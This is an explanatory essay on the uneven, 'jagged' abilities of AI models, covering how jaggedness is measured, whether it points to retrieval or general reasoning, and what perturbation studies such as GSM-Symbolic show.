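# Uneven AI competence as evidence about memorization and about when danger arrives

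## What it means for an AI's abilities to be uneven, and how unevenness is measured

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI model's abilities across tasks, judged against the pattern of human abilities. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares that result with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time. People are right 90.1% of the time, according to the United Nations University.

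Hardly anyone who can win an olympiad medal struggles to read an analog clock, so results like these need explaining. Do models mainly retrieve and recombine material from their training, or could a system that reasons generally be just as uneven? What does the unevenness imply about the order in which dangerous abilities appear, and about how well tests and other signs warn of them? Knowing how a model gets its answers would not settle how dangerous it is, because a model that only recombined known material might still help someone carry out an attack if that material was enough.

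### Some terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have the network guess each next word in an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers to make better guesses more likely. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, demonstrates this process on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a model to imitate solutions written as sentences in a language of 17 symbols. Each sentence gives the starting board and then the tile that moves at each step, so a good guess at the next symbol is a good move. If a model could do this for any scrambled board, one could argue that it had learned to solve the puzzle, so we can conclude very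 little about a model's abilities from the remark that it "only predicts the next word".

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. The reward is verifiable when it comes from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025, in a review quoted by Willison (2025). Karpathy wrote that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone teaching them those strategies directly.

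A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A simple example is the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2025*, which has 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. An answer counts only if it matches the stored answer exactly. A model's scores on a chosen set of tasks make up its capability profile.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can make a model look capable when it has only seen the answer before, so in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask for private test sets that developers keep out of training.

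### Where the idea comes from

The observation that AI abilities are uneven is older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception, a finding now called Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) begins its history of the subject with this paradox, then turns to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

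In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in a report on an experiment with management consultants. Toner explains in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that among tasks that seem about equally hard to people, some lie well inside the frontier of what AI can do, some lie on it and some lie beyond it. People can't tell which are which from how hard the tasks look.

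On 25 July 2024 Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail on very simple ones. His example was a model that could not determine whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the exchange for the American Dialect Society's mailing list and found that Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across it before.

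The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. The 2023 frontier divides tasks that seem similarly difficult. Karpathy's phrase describes a model that does a harder task but fails an easier one, which is more surprising if one expects skills to build on each other. Later writers have used "jaggedness" even more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases in which larger models do worse on certain benchmarks, or in which accuracy falls as a model spends more steps on reasoning.

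The term is still applied to newer models. In April 2025 Mollick suggested "Jagged AGI" for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as broadly capable as a person. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick applied the same label to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

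### What jaggedness is not

A model that falls short of people by the same margin at everything is weak, but its profile is smooth rather than jagged. A model that is strong on average but jagged causes more trouble in practice, because the good average can hide bad local failures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, starts from the experience of getting a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Average accuracy is little help to a user who needs to know which kind of prompt they have.

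Such local failures also occur within a single task. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game in which the correct probabilities for the next board are known exactly. On ordinary sequences, the networks' average error was below 0.0003 bits, against a pass mark of 0.01. On sequences built to test memory of earlier boards, the worst predictions misplaced about a quarter of the probability. Mistakes about a board's category clustered near the numerical cutoffs between categories.

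That clustering distinguishes jaggedness from chance. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, and Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results. A single wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of a weakness, and a low success rate over many runs and several phrasings is much better evidence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes checking a whole profile by scoring a model in ten domains, scoring it again with added delays or fewer aids, and computing the correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the strengths and weaknesses kept their relative places, even if every score fell. If the order changes substantially, the first profile probably depended on the original test conditions.

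No single person is equally good at everything, and Morris and colleagues say that humans are jagged too. They therefore compare models with people in aggregate. A model whose strengths and weaknesses matched the human ones would count as smooth, so jaggedness describes how a model differs from people rather than a property of the model alone.

*How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy, who thinks that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. If that is even roughly right, seeing a person do something hard is good evidence that they can do easier things. A chemist may know no law, but we expect them to be able to read a thermometer. This kind of inference is much less reliable for AI models.

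Some apparent jaggedness comes from comparing results from different models. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy points out that many people judge AI by the silly mistakes of older, free versions, while others use the newest models for hard programming. Comparing the olympiad and clock results may have the same problem, since Deep Think won the medal and the best clock reader may have been another system.

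The contrast still appears within single models, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is only one reviewer's judgment, but it concerns one of the strongest models available in November 2026.

### The Google DeepMind index

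Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a number. An evaluator first picks the tasks, which might represent cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs people actually give to models. Next comes a human baseline for each task, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The evaluator then converts the model's score on each task into a clipped z-score:

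z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human mean, and σ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely human scores spread around that mean. The fraction gives the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below the average person. The rest of the formula caps this value at C in either direction. If C is 3, for example, anything above +3 becomes +3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without a cap, one vastly superhuman result would dominate the profile.

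The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all N tasks, with z̄′ as their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J runs from 0 to C. A model scores 0 if it beats people by the same margin on every task, or if it trails them by the same margin on every task.

The worked example compares two Google models on the AIME and on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

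| Model | Task | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics (AIME 2025, out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics (AIME 2025, out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | +0.47 |

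Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores average 0.49, and each is 1.50 away from that average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's scores average 1.38, and its J is 0.91. The newer model is better overall and less uneven because its visual reasoning score rose by about 1.5 human standard deviations, while its mathematics score rose by only 0.30.

### How much weight the index can bear

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method, and it cannot show that Google's models are getting smoother in general.

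More tasks help only if the evaluator chooses them well. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro took one visual test and ten mathematics contests, and its z-score was the same on every contest. Its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.86, below Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro itself had not changed.

Taking tasks from a theory of human cognition somewhat limits evaluators' freedom to choose them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human abilities, and compares AI models with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Burnell and colleagues list ten different domains, ranging from perception to social cognition, and propose reporting the percentage of people the model outperforms in each. Either list could miss abilities that no human has. Burnell and colleagues deliberately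 defined their domains by what a system can accomplish, without specifying how it does so.

The human baselines in the worked example are less reliable than its decimal scores make them look. Students reach the AIME by doing well in earlier contests, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The visual baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. So the example compares Gemini with talented teenagers in one row and ordinary internet users in the next. If the mathematics baseline were adults in general, the score would probably reach the cap of 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would rise to about 2.0.

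In the formula, σ should be the spread across people, but the 22.8% from LeGris and colleagues is how much the success rate varies from one puzzle to another, so it cannot show where a model would rank among people. Morris and colleagues nevertheless read −1.02 as roughly the bottom 16% of human performance. In the underlying data, 16.7% of participants solved none of the puzzles they tried. A model that solves 41% is presumably ahead of most of them, though each person tried at most five puzzles, so some were just unlucky.

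The human baseline also depends on the number of attempts. People scored 64.2% with three attempts per puzzle and 47.8% on the first attempt. Using the first-attempt figures moves Gemini 2.5 Pro's visual score from −1.02 to −0.29 and its J from 1.50 to 1.14. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want people and models to be tested under the same conditions, with identical instructions, response formats and tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better in mathematics than in visual reasoning under all of these baselines, so the direction of the contrast looks solid, but the size of J changes with the baseline.

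Bad scoring can also create a false pattern. In *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), four models averaged 53.2 on easy tasks and 61.0 on hard ones. The paper attributes this apparent case of the inversion Karpathy described to a scoring rule that favoured long answers, since harder tasks drew longer ones. Faulty questions have a similar effect. Stanford HAI cites a review that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% in one mathematics benchmark to 42% in another, GSM8K.

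The index works worst at the top of the scale. A perfect AIME paper gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 result gives 1.57, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a J of 0.47. On tests with more headroom, the cap on z-scores distorts J. For example, a hypothetical model at +3 in finding software flaws and +1 in planning has a J of 1. If its successor reaches +10 and +2, clipping reduces these scores to 3 and 2, and J drops to 0.5, as if the model's abilities had become more even. Without clipping, J would have risen to 4.

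Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance. That would put it at 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above the human mean, but it would not solve the problem. Percentile profiles have the same limit, since no model can outperform more than 100% of people.

Some achievements have no human spread to divide by. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) was written a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one of the most important open questions in group theory. If the task is to solve a problem that nobody has solved, every human score is zero, so σ is zero and the formula is undefined. Measuring how fast a superhuman spike is growing therefore requires tracking the raw results on that ability.

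## Retrieval and general reasoning: what each account predicts

The two main explanations for uneven AI competence are retrieval and general reasoning. On the retrieval account, a model mainly recalls and blends stored material close to the question, so it succeeds where its training data is dense. On the general-reasoning account, the model has learned procedures that work on problems unlike those in its training data, and its unevenness has some other cause.

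### The retrieval account

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The model may therefore garble a text from its training data or produce mixtures that nobody has written before. Because this account predicts novel-looking output, such output is no objection to it.

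Kambhampati's group tested the idea on Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. When the group disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic, GPT-4's success rate fell sharply, though such changes don't affect ordinary planning software. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned something about a candidate's reasoning, but interviewers now mostly learn who has studied the question banks.

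He counts finding a shortcut to the right answer as reasoning only if the solver can also establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. He thinks models are good at suggesting ideas, and wants separate programs to check those ideas.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gave a version of the account that is harder to refute. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) compares a model to a database that stores programs as well as facts. If a user asks for a poem rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" select a program, and Shakespeare and the poem are its inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different instruction selects a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same way, and the points between stored programs can also be run as programs. Users can therefore get more out of the model than training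 put in, although some of it will be wrong. This explains how a model can handle a poem it has never seen, and why rewording a prompt can change the quality of the result.

Chollet has since moved some way towards the other side. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to tasks a little outside what they know. But they hold that a model's reasoning still depends on its knowledge of the domain in a way that human reasoning does not, and they link jagged intelligence to this dependence. In one of their examples, testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think ARC puzzles as plain grids of integers, and it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the benchmark's colours, which the prompt never mentioned, so the training data very probably contained a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues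 say they can't measure how much this helped.

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her argument in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) on the pattern of AI models' failures. They struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data, and may answer a question perfectly in one wording and badly in an equivalent one. Mitchell concludes that if these systems have internal models of the world at all, those models are not like ours. This claim is weaker than Kambhampati's, and I expect it to survive more evidence.

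Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark, from Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever explains it by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make models excel on tests and disappoint elsewhere. But the first student can still solve new contest problems, so Sutskever's explanation is about narrow skill and doesn't require models to look up memorized answers.

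### The general-reasoning account

The case for general reasoning starts with Sutskever's 2023 argument, which Mitchell also quotes, that a network trained to predict the next word accurately is learning a model of the world. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever lines of thought lead to correct answers. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning is a behaviour, which a model can learn by imitating successful reasoners and then refining what it does. On this view, the "stochastic parrot", a 2021 metaphor for a system that only strings words together by probability, no longer describes reasoning models.

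Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego go further, arguing in a 2026 comment in *Nature* (summarised for the university by Erika Johnson) that current language models already have general intelligence. They point out that no person knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and that we don't take a person's mistakes as proof that they lack general intelligence. They look for breadth across domains and real strength within them. By this standard, a model with uneven abilities can still have general intelligence if its weaknesses leave enough breadth.

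Part of the disagreement with Kambhampati is therefore about what to call reasoning. He requires a solver to be able to justify its method, while Chen and colleagues judge by performance. A model that reliably solved new problems but couldn't tell a sound method from a lucky one would count as reasoning by their standard but not by his.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on invented languages described in plain prose. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so familiar patterns from the training data often led to the wrong output. The models still shifted their answers in the direction the rules required, and sometimes matched a complex translation key exactly, though results varied between models. Like Kambhampati's renamed blocks, these tasks remove familiar surface features, but the models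 did much better on them. The two sets of tasks are too different for this contrast to measure progress since GPT-4, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only follow surface patterns.

A general reasoner could be jagged because its training was uneven. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) demonstrates this at small scale. Training on sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one, improved a model's ability to find a stored item in a long list. Three other kinds of artificial data did not give it that ability. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern in two-layer networks, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences. Shuffling keeps the symbols but destroys their order, so the networks must have gained from the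 structure. A developer who supplied one kind of structure and left out another would get a model with real but uneven skills.

### Positions in between

"Retrieval" can mean several things, the simplest of which is recalling an answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how a tester can detect this by hiding part of a benchmark question and asking the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models could restore missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, far more often than chance would allow, so they had probably seen the questions before.

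A model might instead recall a procedure and apply it to a new case. Someone who remembers the formula for the slope of a line can find the slope between two points that no textbook has used. This is retrieval in Chollet's sense, but many people would also call it reasoning. Retrieval and reasoning can also work together. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models got better at mathematics, science and coding when given a searchable library of steps from earlier solutions.

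A cue-driven rule differs from both retrieval and general reasoning. Mitchell describes an image network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training images of malignant lesions. The network had not stored answers for new photographs, and it did not judge them by the lesion alone. A language model can similarly answer from a prominent feature of a question, such as a short distance, even when that feature doesn't determine the answer.

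### The argument from jaggedness to retrieval

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Models solve problems that defeat experts, yet fail tasks that most people find easy.
2. A system that reasoned generally would not do this, because procedures good enough for the hard problems would also handle the easy ones.
3. A system that mainly retrieved would do this, because training data covers some topics densely and others thinly.
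4. So models mainly retrieve.

The observation is solid, but the claim about general reasoners is much weaker, because "easy" here means easy for people. In Patel's interview, Sutskever suggests that evolution gave humans a great deal of help with vision and movement. A reasoner without that help might well have more trouble reading a clock face than doing algebra. But Sutskever also points out that people learn mathematics and programming robustly, though evolution can't have prepared them for either, and he infers that humans may simply be better learners. Even if they are, a system can reason beyond its training data without doing so as well as a person.

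Testing the retrieval account requires a measure of how densely the training data covers each topic that doesn't depend on the model's performance. If the model's failure on a topic is the only evidence that the data was thin there, the account fits any pattern of successes and failures, so it can't be used to predict which pattern will occur.

Even if a retrieving system would almost certainly be jagged, what matters is how much more likely jaggedness is under retrieval than under general reasoning. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this explicit. For an observation E:

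odds on retrieval after E = odds before E × P(E | retrieval) / P(E | general reasoning)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at even odds and treats the two accounts as the only options. They give jaggedness a probability of 0.9 under retrieval and 0.7 under general reasoning with uneven training. The ratio is about 1.3, so jaggedness raises belief in retrieval from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 0.56. An observation with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 has a ratio of 8 and raises belief to 0.89. If a researcher looks for that observation and doesn't find it, belief falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

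Someone who starts at even odds between retrieval and general reasoning, and thinks a general reasoner has only a 0.1 chance of being jagged, would raise their probability of retrieval to 0.90 after seeing jaggedness alone. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a general reasoner's chance of being jagged is closer to 0.1 or 0.7. The experiments with procedural data support a higher figure, at least for systems whose developers train some skills much more than others.

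Collecting more odd failures adds little evidence, because once we know that a model is jagged, both accounts lead us to expect more of them. Treating ten examples as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of retrieval, would wrongly raise belief in retrieval to about 0.93.

### Observations that separate the accounts

Better evidence comes from cases where the accounts predict different results. The table shows the results we would expect from a model that relied entirely on retrieval or entirely on general reasoning.

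| What the model does | Reworded question, same answer | One number changed, so the answer changes | What success should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | Often fails | Gives the old answer | How often that question appeared in training |
| Recalls a procedure | Succeeds if the new wording still calls up the procedure | Succeeds | How often the procedure appeared |
| Follows a cue | Depends on whether the cue survives | Repeats its answer if the cue survives | How reliably the cue goes with the right answer |
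| Reasons generally | Succeeds if it understands the wording | Succeeds | Mastery of the underlying skills, even where the exact procedure is rare |

Changing a number in a problem is a good test for recalled answers, because a model that is only remembering should give the same answer as before. The test does little to separate recalled procedures from general reasoning. Sensitivity to rewording is more ambiguous evidence, since a model might reason well but misread an unusual sentence.

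In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to school mathematics problems that their models could solve without written reasoning. They found some memorization, but the models mostly recomputed their answers, especially when allowed to reason in writing.

To interpret a model's success on problems that are common in its training data, we need to know whether that success depends on how often the exact problem appears or how often its type does. A model that does well only on the sums that appear most often is probably recalling answers, while one that does well on any sum of a common type may have learned a method through practice, as people do. Distinguishing a large library of procedures from general reasoning is hardest, and requires problems that no single stored procedure can solve. AI could not have recalled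 the answers to the open problems it solved in 2026, since nobody had written them down, but it could still have found them by combining known techniques in a new way.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer given by two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope between two points for both.

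The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. That is far too expensive to do millions of times, so they used an estimate called an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and L(x, θ) is its prediction error on document x. The function f measures the probability the model assigns to the answer under study. The gradients, marked ∇, show how L and f change when the parameters change slightly. H describes the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the parameters would shift if the document had more weight in training. As a check, the team removed high-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

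For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even when the team counted partial answers spread over several documents.

The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show how to solve the problem. For the slope questions, documents giving the method in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One contained JavaScript code for finding the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues found this kind of correlation in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. It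 mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

This is good evidence that the models were not recalling answers on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence of general reasoning, because the correlations mostly held only within each task. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations. Chollet's database of programs would produce the same result. The team also chose tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, so the study explains some of the models' successes but provides little evidence about the failures that make a profile jagged.

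Ruis and colleagues also raise the possibility that the documents that mattered for reasoning were rare ones they missed, since they searched only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They reply that the sample did contain answers, but these weren't influential. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to reasoning steps in documents outside the top 500. They found a complete answer for only one question, so the reply is stronger for single steps than for whole solutions. The relevance of the top-ranked documents is probably the better argument. It would be a strange coincidence if documents explaining slopes kept ranking highest for slope questions while the model was relying on something else.

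The later paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites tracing studies that found a similar contrast, with knowledge drawing on something like memorization and reasoning on something like generalization. The factual side is less clear-cut, though, because some influential documents support a correct fact without stating it. The paper also warns that attribution works poorly when a model's accuracy is near chance, which seriously limits its use for tracing the causes of jagged failures.

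### Jaggedness without look-up

The small networks that Tsiokos trained in 2026 give a more direct test of whether jaggedness requires retrieval. They learned an artificial game in which each board has four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters. A low total turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, middling with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities for low and high swap. To predict well, a network must add up the weights in the first slot and remember the switch through any run of middling boards.

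There are 810,000 ways to write one board and about 656 billion ways to write two boards in a row. The networks had around 40,000 parameters and trained on freshly generated games, so they could not have worked by storing sequences and looking them up.

Tsiokos compared the networks with a simple predictor that uses the current board but ignores history. The predictor's average error was 0.0135 bits, at least 45 times that of each network. But on the sequences built to test memory, its worst error was 0.188, compared with about 0.25 for each network.

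Thin training data is a plausible explanation for the networks' failures there, since a run of eight middling boards occurs by chance only about once in 65,000 tries. Tsiokos therefore added such runs to the training data in a later experiment. This reduced the worst errors on long histories, but none of the nine networks that received only the records passed every test. Of 42 histories that still caused large errors in the cases he examined, 20 involved a misread board, 3 involved a memory problem, and 19 remained unexplained.

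Other experiments kept the training data identical and changed how information reached the prediction. In one, the networks also learned to output the slot totals, but the prediction couldn't use that output. Across three runs, they misclassified 331, 725 and 637 of the 24,435 possible boards. When Tsiokos connected the totals to the prediction, these figures fell to 117, 43 and 39. In another experiment, he supplied the exact totals. The networks misclassified 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible value had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the totals were encoded as fractions.

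If gaps in the data alone determined where a network fails, these changes should have made no difference. Evidently a network can learn most of a rule and still fail in particular places, and some of those failures can come from how it handles information internally. Jaggedness is therefore less surprising in a system that doesn't rely on look-up, which weakens the inference from jaggedness to retrieval. How much it weakens the inference for large language models is uncertain, because Tsiokos studied only one family of artificial tasks, with three runs per condition.

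## Problems solved in their standard form and failed when altered

A perturbation test compares a model's performance on a problem before and after a controlled change to the problem, which can help distinguish retrieval from general reasoning. Researchers have repeated some of these tests on several generations of models, and the results have changed a great deal.

### Five ways to alter a problem

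The simplest alteration is to change the numbers, which tests whether a model is recalling the answer. But a model that reasons correctly may also get the new version wrong if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

Adding an irrelevant statement tests whether a model works out which facts matter or follows a cue-driven rule, such as subtracting whenever the text mentions something smaller. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a problem that runs roughly as follows:

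> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a little smaller than average. How many kiwis does Oliver have?

The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both correctly calculated that Oliver picked 88 on Sunday, but then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A sensible reader might also assume the extra statement is there for a reason, which is the weakness of this kind of test.

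Renaming the terms in a problem keeps its logic but removes the words that might prompt a familiar solution. It also removes any legitimate help those words gave. Most people would find it easier to keep track of a red block on a blue block than of two objects and a relation that are all named with random strings of letters.

Scrambling the text, for example by reversing the letters of every word, means the model has to restore the problem before solving it, so a failure could come from either step.

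Changing a problem's rules goes further, because it deliberately changes the answer. In base nine, which has no digit 9, 35 + 46 is 82 rather than 81. A model that always applies the usual base-ten procedure will get this wrong, however well it adds. But people have little practice with base nine either, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model can't adapt or adapts with some mistakes.

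### Early findings

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, was an early study of how language models perform when a task's rules are changed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites it as part of the evidence that models often recite procedures instead of reasoning robustly.

*Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, examined how well models decode text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) say it found that text probability heavily influences performance. A model undoing a cipher does better if the hidden message is a likely sentence, although the cipher works the same way for an unlikely one. One would expect this from a system trained to predict likely text. It doesn't show that the model can't apply the cipher at all. People reading bad handwriting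 also do better when they can guess the next word.

*GSM-Symbolic*, by a team mostly from Apple, attracted the most attention of these studies. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new questions. It also included harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with an irrelevant statement like the one about small kiwis. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

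| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They showed models eight solved versions of the same question before the version with an irrelevant statement added. This mostly didn't help, though a few of the weaker models improved a lot. Even o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, made some strange mistakes. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year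 before. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90, although the supplies cost $291.

### The objections to GSM-Symbolic

Changing the names and numbers had a much smaller effect than adding an irrelevant statement, and critics soon argued that much of it could be chance. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made the case in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. If a model has probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is:

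√(N × p × (1 − p))

For 100 questions and p = 0.74, roughly Llama 3 8B's success rate, the standard deviation is 4.4 questions. Scores on different sets of 100 questions should therefore vary by several points even if the model reasons the same way each time. Llama's scores on the 50 new sets ranged from about 69% to 81%, no wider than chance would produce.

The comparison with the original questions has the same problem. When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, they treated the original score as exact, though it also came from only 100 questions. They concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

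The new questions may also have been harder. In the one template that the paper printed in full, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that the small model Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with these larger numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost across the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points. Harder arithmetic could therefore explain some of the drop, but estimates from a single template can't establish how much.

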